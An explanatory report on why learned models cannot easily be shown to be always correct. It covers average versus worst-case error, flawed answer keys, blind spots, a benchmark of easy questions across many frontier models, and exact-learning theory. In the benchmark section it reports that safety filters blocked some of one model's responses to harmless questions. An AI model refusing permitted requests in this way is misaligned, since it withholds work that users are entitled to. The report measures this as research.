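# Whether a learned model can be always correct, and why hidden blind spots persist

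## What would it mean for a model to be always correct?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs agree with the answers attached to the examples. Image classifiers, game-playing systems and the language models behind chatbots are all learned models. Since nobody wrote down the rule that such a model follows, people judge it mainly by testing it on inputs whose answers they know and counting the mistakes. Some models now make so few mistakes that it can seem fair to call them "always correct", a phrase that can express quite different claims. A test score supports some of these claims far better than others.

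Reading handwritten digits is a good small example. MNIST, a dataset researchers have used since the 1990s, consists of 70,000 grey images of single digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. A model learns from 60,000 of them, the training examples. The other 10,000 form a held-out test set, which the model does not see during training, so it cannot raise its score by memorising the examples. The score also depends a good deal on the input distribution, which is how often each possible input turns up. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a reconstruction of the dataset's history, found that half of the test images come from high-school students and half from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose neat digits account for little of the total error. A model would therefore show close to double its official error rate if only the students used it.

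Suppose a digit reader gets all 10,000 test images right. Calling it "always correct" could mean three things. The weakest is that it made no errors on those particular images. A stronger claim is that errors are rare on a stated distribution, for example that the model misreads fewer than one in a thousand digits from the kind of people who supplied the test set. The test gives statistical support for this claim, and more images give stronger support, but the support no longer holds if the digits come from different kinds of writers. The strongest claim is that the model makes no error on any valid input, however rare the input and whoever wrote it.

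Even the statistical claim needs some care. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports 99.91% accuracy on the MNIST test, or nine mistakes in 10,000 images. The system takes a majority vote among several networks, and for their best result the researchers chose the components that had scored highest on that same test. Random combinations of components averaged about 19 mistakes. The selected system would therefore probably make more than nine mistakes on another 10,000 images.

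### Average error and worst-case error

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, give the mathematical form of the difference. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on an input x, which is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let μ be the input distribution and X the set of valid inputs. Then:

average error = E[ℓ(x)], where x follows the distribution μ

worst-case error = sup ℓ(x), over every x in X

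E stands for the expectation, an average that weights each input by how often it turns up. The supremum, sup, is here simply the largest loss that occurs anywhere in X, so a single wrong answer puts the worst-case error at 1. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random. For them ℓ(x) becomes the probability of a wrong answer to x, and the worst case can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.)

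An example from the same paper shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The inputs are strings of d binary digits, all equally likely. The right answer is always 0, and the model answers 0 to every string except the all-zeros string, to which it answers 1. With d = 100, the model fails on one of about 10³⁰ strings.

György and colleagues also describe a pair of rules that a learner could more easily confuse. Both rules treat the two halves of a string as numbers and compare them. The intended rule answers 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one. A model that has learned "greater than" instead is wrong exactly when the two numbers are equal.

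| Digits in the string | Average error, fails on the all-zeros string | Average error, fails on every tie | Worst-case error of either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |

As strings get longer, the average error approaches zero but the worst-case error stays the same. The average also assumes that all strings are equally likely. In an application where most comparisons are ties, the second model would be wrong most of the time. György and colleagues point out more generally that the worst-case error equals the highest average error that any input distribution could produce, because a distribution can put all its weight on the inputs where the model fails. If every string has some chance of turning up, an average error of exactly zero means that no string gets a wrong answer, but an average of 10⁻³⁰ does not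 guarantee this.

Average accuracy is of limited help to a person with one question. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that score measures accuracy over a distribution of questions and does not guarantee that this answer is correct.

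### Refuting the claim and confirming it

One misread digit refutes the claim that a model is right on every valid input, but it barely weakens the claim that errors are rare. Confirming the first claim is much harder than refuting it, because it requires either checking every valid input or finding a proof that covers them all. Such a proof requires reasoning about the model's internal workings.

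Exhaustive checking is possible when the inputs are few. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) runs a small model on all 64⁴ of its valid inputs, about 17 million sequences. This determines the model's average error under every possible distribution over those inputs. But the number of inputs quickly becomes too large to check. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and checking them all at the speed of his university's machine would have taken 30,000 years. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 shades each, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.

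Dijkstra asked why his multiplier should be correct for every pair of numbers when it would multiply only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. He answered that programmers write in terms of variables and do not know in advance which values will arise, so they can ignore the particular values only if the circuit multiplies every pair correctly. People who build a learned model into a larger system are in much the same position, although many of them can tolerate a small error rate, which a programmer could not tolerate in a multiplier.

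### Valid inputs and right answers

The claim that a model is always correct assumes a set of valid inputs and, for each one, a fact about which answers are right. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as correct. Arithmetic has good specifications, such as the one for a task Amit and colleagues use, counting the primes up to a given whole number below one billion. Anyone can tell whether an input is valid, and each valid input has one right answer, even if nobody has worked it out. "Always correct" also has a definite meaning when a specification allows several right answers, or any answer within a stated distance of the true count.

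The correct answer is less clear for images of digits. Nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images are grey noise, and nobody has a rule that separates the noise from badly written sevens. Some marks lie halfway between a 4 and a 9. Two people could make the same marks while meaning different digits, so asking the writer would not give the image a single correct label. György and colleagues distinguish reasoning tasks, where the rules fix the set of correct responses, from image or speech recognition, where only the data define the solution.

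The same difficulty arises in safety-critical applications. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that no one can turn the requirement that a classifier recognise pedestrians correctly into a formal statement that existing verification tools could analyse. To get round this problem, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose letting a driving simulator define the valid inputs. The simulator's settings record where each pedestrian stands, so every image has a known right answer. The resulting claim covers every scene the simulator could generate, but it covers real streets only so far as they resemble those scenes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that learned models suit problems like pedestrian recognition precisely because they do not need a specification.

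Open-ended requests are even less like arithmetic. No list of correct condolence letters exists, and reasonable people would disagree about many candidates. Developers therefore substitute something checkable, such as a scoring guide or a set of automatic tests, and language models increasingly write these too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that the guide or test set then becomes the working definition of "correct" for everything that relies on it.

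A specification may omit something people wanted. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of software repairs with machine-checked proofs, describes a specification that required a fallback result in two error cases but never stated what text the program should return, so a repair that returned the wrong text would still have passed. A machine can prove that a program meets its specification, but according to *SWE-Proof*, no machine can decide whether the specification covers the right things.

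### When the answer key is wrong

In practice, the "right answer" in a test is a label that a person or program supplied. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported it. They found 15 errors among 10,000 labels in MNIST and 2,916 among 50,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 1,428 of the mislabeled ImageNet photographs, a majority of workers agreed on one other label. The rest, about half, had no agreed replacement because the workers thought that both labels they were offered fitted, thought that neither did, or reached no majority.

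A model with a perfect score on MNIST's 10,000 test images would have given ten answers that most human readers reject, because most workers saw a different digit for ten of the 15 doubtful labels. An and colleagues' system makes nine mistakes, already fewer than the number of doubtful labels. At that level, a higher score may only mean that a model has learned to reproduce errors in the labels. Northcutt and colleagues saw signs of this in larger networks, which agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled images more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often.

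Tests for current language models also contain errors, often on a larger scale. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in its own FrontierMath test, and it revised 135 of them and removed 12.

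Clear rules do not prevent such errors either. In a test on income tax, the program that generated the reference answers omitted the instruction that one line of the form cannot go below zero. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the instruction, 27 of the 300 answers changed. Such mistakes can be corrected because the tax rules determine the right figure, but no comparable rule determines the right label for a mark halfway between a 4 and a 9.

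### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a set of inputs on which a model fails repeatedly and which its usual tests do not reveal. The model that mishandles ties has one, because it fails on every tie, and a random test of any practical size on 100-digit strings would almost certainly contain no ties.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a coherent set of images, united by a concept humans can understand, on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest of the data. Coherence is essential because without it, anyone could collect a model's mistakes and call them a blind spot with 0% accuracy. If a classifier gets 90% of the photographs of zebras with people right, the 10% it gets wrong do not show that it cannot handle zebras with people.

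Coherent failures are easy to find when the data already label the group, such as by the gender of the person in the picture. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) focuses on rare, unlabeled groups, whose failures an overall score can easily hide.

A language model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so random variation can look like a blind spot. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put each of 544 easy questions to 18 models six times. On their strictest measure of consistency, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions with mixed results. Six runs separate blind spots from random variation only roughly, because a model that answers a question correctly one time in three will still get it wrong all six times in about 9% of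 cases.

A blind spot lies within a task that the model otherwise does well, so it differs from a task the model cannot do at all. A digit reader fails on Chinese characters, for example, but any test on them would make this obvious. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions in fours, each a slight variation on the others, and in one group on spatial reasoning 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions in a combined 11 of 324. General inability can hardly explain this pattern. Whether it amounts to a blind spot depends on what the failed version has in common with other inputs, and on whether the models fail on those as well.

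Some apparent model failures are errors in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) counts a model error only if the problem is well posed and the reference answer is right. It separates these errors from cases where the grader rejected a correct answer or where the problem or its reference solution was defective. A faulty answer key can produce failures that look much like a blind spot. In the tax test, a model that followed the instructions would have appeared to fail consistently on just those returns where the zero limit made a difference, even though its answers were correct.

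## How reliably do the best current models answer easy questions?

Most tests of language models consist of hard questions, because those separate strong models from weak ones. Such tests show little about how often a strong model gets a question wrong that almost anyone could answer. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* measures this. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of its questions correctly on a single try, but their scores fall to between 80.5% and 92.4% when all 16 tries at a group of similar questions must be correct.

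### How the researchers chose the questions

The exam was based on social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. The researchers wrote new questions of the same kinds, called seeds. Each seed had to test one basic skill, such as counting objects or reordering a string of letters, and getting it wrong had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

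The researchers then wrote variants of each seed that changed the names, clause order or picture layout but tested the same skill at the same difficulty. One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. Its variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. At least one model, this time from a panel of seven, also had to fail each variant.

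The final exam has 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture, in 136 groups of one seed question and three variants. Four people answered every candidate seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If fewer than three of them got it right, the researchers dropped the seed and its variants. A quality check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115 groups.

A single person answered 90.8% of the remaining seeds correctly, usually within about a minute. The best models scored higher, but the scores are not comparable. The researchers discarded the seeds that people found hardest, which raised the human average from 80.3%, and kept only questions that some model failed, which lowers the models' scores.

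### How to score repeated runs

In their six runs at each question, the 18 models had no search or code tools. Let c be the number of right answers in the six runs, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four runs out of six. The scores for one question are:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

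Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four runs is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the wrong answer.

For a family, Kelly and colleagues combine the scores of its four questions:

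family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄), where a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 scores

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄, where b₁ to b₄ are the pass^4 scores

Family pass^4 is the chance that a model gets all 16 runs right, four on each of four questions. Family pass@4 is the chance that it gets at least one of the 16 right. All 18 models score 98.5% or more on family pass@4, so this measure hardly separates them. Nearly every model can therefore sometimes answer some version of nearly every question.

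The table gives average scores for eight of the models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning. GPT models come from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic. The last column is pass@1 raised to the power of 16, which is what family pass^4 would be if every answer had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | If errors were independent |
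|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
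| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

Small differences on one try become large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on pass@1 and by 29.4 on family pass^4. Part of the gap comes from safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Claude's responses to these harmless questions. Its family pass^4 score would be 67.4% if blocked and cut-off responses counted as right.

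Family pass^4 has risen quickly, from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that played no part in choosing the questions, to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. But earlier in the year, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on tasks that require a series of actions and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose. They measure consistency separately from accuracy, whereas a gain in either can raise family pass^4.

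### Errors that compound and errors that recur

Even a low error rate matters when someone uses a model many times. If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that n answers are all right is pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake. To have a 99% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake, it must make no more than about one error in 100,000 answers.

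For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same formula gives 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the model's family pass^4 is 92.4%. The actual figure is higher because the model's errors keep falling on the same questions. If the errors were random, almost every question would have at least one right answer in four runs, so pass@4 would be close to 100%, and pass^4 would be about 91%. The actual pass@4 is 97.9%, and the actual pass^4 is 97.5%. Even though they are rounded, the published scores fit only one breakdown of the model's 73 wrong answers: it missed 11 questions in all six runs, one question in five of the six runs, and two questions in one run each.

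The pass^4 of 97.5% on individual questions nearly accounts for the family score. If the failing questions were scattered at random among the families, the family score would be 0.975⁴, or about 90.4%. The actual score is two points higher because some failing questions share a family, so fewer families fail.

The 70% figure still applies to a person who picks 16 of the exam's questions at random and asks each one once. The 16 runs behind a family score involve only four different questions, so a model with recurring errors has fewer chances to fail. It makes mistakes as often as its single-try accuracy implies, but on fewer questions. Asking again also helps little when errors recur. On the 12 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong in at least five of six runs, a majority vote would have been wrong on all 12.

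GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, varies much more between runs. Its pass@4 is more than 24 points above its pass^4, so it answers many questions correctly in some runs but not in others. Its errors are still concentrated on certain questions. If it had the same 74.8% chance of success on every question, its pass^4 would be 31%, about half its actual score.

Tests of harder tasks have found the same contrast. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of how well models track changes to land in satellite images, asked each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 of them, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeed in 29% of single runs. When all eight runs must succeed, GLM-5.2 scores 16% and Kimi K3 scores zero. The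 single-run rate alone does not show that GLM-5.2 handles some of the tasks dependably and Kimi K3 practically none.

How consistently a model repeats its errors varies with the kind of task. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested reasoning about cause and effect with invented datasets. On 34 tasks graded right or wrong, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three runs on 32 tasks and in one or two runs on the other two. It therefore failed none of them consistently, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out consistent failures on this kind of task.

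### What more reasoning corrects

Users can set how much reasoning many current models write out before they answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9% at both its low and its highest setting, but the highest setting raises its pass^4 from 90.7% to 97.5% and its family pass^4 from 74.3% to 92.4%. The extra reasoning thus removed most of the errors that varied between runs, but it did not reduce the number of questions that the model hardly ever got right.

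More reasoning helps some skills much more than others. It raises Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain is 28.5 points for following strict instructions on format or content and 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures. A model can recheck a calculation by writing it out again, but more writing may not help if it misread the picture.

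### Where the failures fall

About 73% of the wrong answers come from visual perception errors, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common errors are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of these answers are almost right, such as a count off by one. In another 8%, the model answers a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes after reading one failed response for each question and model. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual errors.

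People and models find different questions hard. On the original pool of seeds, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%. Models had the reverse order on the final seeds, scoring 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. Only the order is comparable because the two pools differ, but the reversal means that people can't reliably predict where a model will fail from what they find easy.

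The failures are also narrow. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failing question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. Someone who tried three versions of a question and found no problem could easily miss a failure on the fourth. However, different models often fail on the same version. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. The spatial question that 15 of the 18 models failed is an extreme case. Such shared errors make a second model less useful as a check on the first.

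The exam's variants change the content of a question, so one version could be slightly harder than another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing only the wording. They rephrased factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and removed the randomness from the models' answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, because losses on some questions largely cancelled gains on others. Yet for up to 23% of questions, a model got the original wording right and most of the rewordings wrong, or the reverse. All 13 models tested are now old, the strongest being GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

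For a narrow enough task, a researcher can find where the errors begin. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested multiplication exhaustively and found that GPT-5.2, another older model, gets every product right as long as neither number exceeds 126. For 127 × 82, it answers 10,314 instead of 10,414. The model had to reply with the number alone and had no calculator. This error-free range holds only for one wording of the request. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, got every product right up to 15 × 15 with one wording but only up to 12 × 12 with another.

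### How far to trust the exam

The exam includes only questions that some model failed and close variants of those questions, so its error rates are probably higher than a random sample of everyday easy questions would give. Developers released 16 of the 18 models after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those particular models. But models tend to share failures, so the selection probably still raises their error rates somewhat.

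Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each final answer against the key. Claude Fable 5.2 then audited the rejected answers and flagged 3% of them, about 170, as possibly right. One or two questions with a wrong key would produce roughly that many if all 18 models answered them correctly in all six runs. Such questions would matter most for the top-scoring models, since they could account for one or two of the 11 that GPT-6.2 Astra always got wrong. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it could not catch wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Short answers make grading easier here than in some other subjects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* audited physics tests and traced 63% of the apparent model errors to faults in the tests themselves.

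The human solvers saw only the seeds, so the variants, which make up three-quarters of the questions, depend on the reviewers' judgement. The spatial question that 15 models got wrong is a variant. A wrong answer key would produce the same result, although the reviewers found the question unambiguous. The variants show no sign of a general problem, since each of the 12 best models has seed and variant scores that differ by at most 4.5 points.

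The researchers also work for Google, which develops seven of the 18 models, and they used Gemini to generate most of the pictures. The results show no obvious favouritism, since OpenAI's models took the first two places and did best on the questions with pictures. Google has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking the answers.

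## Can learning from examples guarantee the right answer on every input?

Learning theory studies what training could achieve in principle, and its guarantees are much stronger for average error than for worst-case error. A moderate number of random examples can ensure that errors are rare. But two rules may differ on so few inputs that no practical number of random examples would reveal which one is right. Well-chosen examples can solve this problem for some tasks, usually because the person who chooses them already knows the rule.

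### What the standard guarantee promises

A linear classifier is one of the simplest learned models. It multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some linear classifier gives the right answer to every input. A learner, meaning a training procedure, receives n random inputs with their right answers and picks any weights that fit them all. György and colleagues give the standard result for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

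average error = O(d log(n/δ) / n)

Here δ is the chance of an unlucky set of examples, and O stands for an unstated constant. If that constant were 1, a million examples with d = 64 and δ = 0.01 would limit the average error to about 0.12%. Demanding more confidence by reducing δ to 0.0001 would raise the limit only to 0.15%.

The guarantee holds for every input distribution, however many possible inputs there are. A rare input will probably be missing from the training examples, but it will be just as rare in use, so getting it wrong adds little to the average error. A model can therefore meet the guarantee and still get a rare input wrong every time. The limit on average error shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, and it applies only while inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

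### Learning with a teacher

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set a stricter goal called exact learning, in which the learner must stop after a finite time and name one rule that is right on every input. In Angluin's setting, the learner can also ask a teacher two kinds of question. With a membership query, the learner asks for the right answer to one input. With an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts the rule or returns a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong.

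Angluin illustrates the queries with poker, where the task is to learn when one hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of the same value. The teacher could return the same two hands as a counterexample, because the pair of twos fits the rule but loses.

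Few teachers can reliably judge a complete rule, so Angluin also considers a substitute. The learner checks its proposed rule against random examples and accepts it if it finds no error. For the i-th proposal it needs

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) examples

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first proposal must pass about 5,300 random tests. The result is then only "probably approximately correct", a standard the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is below ε. Replacing the teacher's acceptance with random tests therefore removes the guarantee that the result is exactly correct.

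Learning a rule exactly can be far harder than learning it approximately. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for a single string of n binary digits and "no" for all others. Each query may eliminate just one candidate, so exact learning can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Learning an approximately correct rule takes a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to n, because a learner that has never seen the special string can pick the wrong unseen string and still have a small average error.

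Other rules are much easier to learn exactly, such as those that require several conditions to hold at once, where each condition has the form "A or B" or "A or not B". The learner starts with every possible condition and uses each counterexample to remove at least one that does not belong. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, but Angluin's method needs at most 201², or 40,401, equivalence queries. The teacher has the hard task of finding a counterexample whenever one exists.

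### Two rules that random examples rarely separate

Most training uses no such teacher. György and colleagues ask how many random examples a learner needs to identify a rule exactly, and their answer depends on how often the candidate rules disagree. Take two rules, and let p be the probability that they give different answers to a random input. The chance that n random examples all miss the disagreement is

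(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np

If none of the n training examples shows where the two rules differ, the data look the same whichever rule is right, so any rule the learner returns is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Each example has probability p of showing the difference, so all n miss it with probability at least 1 − np, and the learner's probabilities of failure in the two cases add up to at least that much. If n is below 1/(2p), this sum is more than 1/2, so the learner fails on at least one of the rules with probability at least 1/4.

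The earlier comparison of two numbers shows how large n may have to be. The rules "greater than or equal" and "greater than" differ only on ties, and two random 32-bit numbers tie with probability p = 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. With fewer than 2³¹ random examples (about 2.1 billion), every learner fails on one of the rules with probability at least 1/4. With a million examples, that minimum is almost 1/2, about the same as choosing between the rules by coin toss. A 99% chance of seeing at least one tie would require about 20 billion examples.

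These examples have no obvious flaw. Every possible pair of numbers can turn up, about half of the answers are 1, and both rules are linear classifiers. A learner that picks the wrong rule has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. György and colleagues stress that such a shortcut is sometimes unavoidable, in which case the particular learner is not at fault.

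The rules that differ only on the all-zeros string are even harder to tell apart. For strings of d digits, learning the rule exactly requires on the order of 2ᵈ random examples, nearly as many as there are inputs. But about d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the average error below 1/d.

A developer who thought of ties could resolve the ambiguity by adding a single one to the training data. However, a complicated task has a vast number of possible rules that differ on small sets of inputs, and the developer would have to anticipate each difference.

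### Why ordinary networks have no advantage

The argument so far shows only that a learner fails on at least one of the rules, which may not be the intended one. A program that ignores its training data and always returns "greater than or equal" would be right whenever that was the intended rule. György and colleagues show that ordinary neural networks have no such advantage, because their training is symmetric.

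A simple fully connected network treats all input digits alike and both labels alike. Swapping the 0 and 1 labels throughout the training data swaps its answers, and reordering the input digits makes the learned rule follow the new order. Swapping the left and right numbers in every example and then swapping the labels turns examples of "greater than or equal" into examples of "greater than". The network must therefore be equally likely to fail on each rule, and with fewer than 2³¹ random examples, that probability is at least 1/4.

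According to György and colleagues, a similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers distinguish between positions in a string, but they initially treat all symbols alike. Exchanging 0s and 1s within both numbers reverses the comparison, so the argument can use this exchange instead of swapping the two numbers.

These results apply to networks that start from random weights and learn the task from examples alone. A language model that has already read about comparing numbers, or whose instructions state the rule, has information beyond the examples, so the proof does not show that it will fail on ties.

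### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the right rule can choose examples that teach it far more efficiently than random sampling. György and colleagues prove this for one particular learner, the maximum-margin classifier, which can learn any linear classifier on binary strings of length d from at most 2d + 2 chosen examples. For two 32-bit numbers, d is 64, so at most 130 examples are needed instead of billions.

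The maximum-margin classifier places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples determine where the boundary goes, so the others could be left out. The proof shows that the direction of the boundary depends on at most d + 1 pairs, each with one example from each side, so it depends on at most 2d + 2 examples. A teaching set is a set of examples that leads a learner to the right rule.

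A teaching set works only for the learner it was designed for. György and colleagues expect a multi-layer network to do very poorly with the same 130 examples, because many other rules would fit them and nothing would lead the network to the right one. More flexible learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest set for a powerful learner may be infeasible.

Even a teaching set that guarantees a model will eventually learn the right rule may not help it learn quickly. In simulations, György and colleagues trained linear classifiers on such sets by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. Progress was so slow that they had to plot training time on an exponential scale. The usual training objective can also work against exactness. György and colleagues cite an experiment by the computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer started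 with weights that solved a logic task perfectly. Further training on examples of the same task could destroy that solution.

### Teaching the steps of a method

Examples can also show how to reach an answer. György and colleagues tested this on simple logic problems. A problem might state that anyone frail is grumpy and that someone is frail, then ask whether that person is grumpy. The problems had up to 40 rules and took up to six steps to solve.

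The researchers used two programs to generate the problems. One picks rules and facts at random and works out what follows from them. The other first sets which statements are true, then writes rules and facts to match. Both programs cover the whole range of problems, but with different frequencies. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, a network that was nearly perfect on problems from one program did not do as well on problems from the other.

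György and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer, using only problems from the first generator. One learned to give the answer directly, and the other learned from worked solutions that derive one new fact at a time. The second version did much better on problems from both generators, with an accuracy of 1.0 on the first and 0.999 on the other.

The worked solutions broke the task into small steps that the network could learn more easily, but they did not produce exact learning. The test used only 2,048 random problems, so the remaining errors amount to a few failures. They still matter for the perfect score, because the first generator can also produce the problems that the model got wrong, but happened not to in the test.

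### Arithmetic that a network provably learns

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that exact learning is possible under suitable conditions. Its networks add binary numbers much as a person does on paper, by adding the digits in each column and carrying. Each training example shows one small step, for instance that two 1s in a column give 0 and a carry of 1. Learning to add two 10-digit binary numbers takes 40 training examples, four for each column, although there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible pairs. The network's rounded output becomes its next input, and the sum is complete after at most 20 rounds.

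The proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer in the limit where that layer becomes infinitely wide. In this limit, known formulas describe what training will produce. The researchers encode the training examples as vectors at right angles to each other, which keeps interference between them small. For each output digit, the average prediction of the trained networks is then

w₁ × (matching steps that set the digit to 1) + w₀ × (other steps that set it to 1)

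A step matches if its condition holds in the current input. The weight w₁ is positive, and w₀ is zero or negative. If the digit should be 0, no matching step sets it to 1, so the prediction is not positive. If the digit should be 1, exactly one matching step sets it to 1, and the prediction is positive as long as fewer than −w₁/w₀ other steps also set it to 1. For addition, this ratio is at least 4, and at most one other step sets the digit to 1. Rounding positive predictions to 1 and all others to 0 therefore gives the right digit every time.

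An individual network deviates from this average because its starting weights are random, so the researchers average the outputs of many networks before rounding. The number of networks required grows no faster than the square of the number of digits. With probability 1 − δ, the combined system then gets every possible sum right, where δ is the chance that training fails. Valiant's standard also allows an error rate ε after successful training, which this result does not.

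Back de Luca and colleagues prove the same for multiplication and for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", from which a programmer can build any computation that fits in the available memory. But the conditions are demanding. Real networks have finite width, and ordinary training data are not specially encoded. The examples must also include every step of a method the researchers already know. The number of digits is fixed in advance, so longer numbers require new training. The researchers trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only for the simplest task, rearranging binary digits.

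The result therefore does not apply to a language model that learned arithmetic from text, such as GPT-5.2, which answered 127 × 82 incorrectly. The result is also compatible with the lower bound of György and colleagues, because that bound concerns random examples of a complete task. Here the researchers choose the examples, and each one teaches a single step.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

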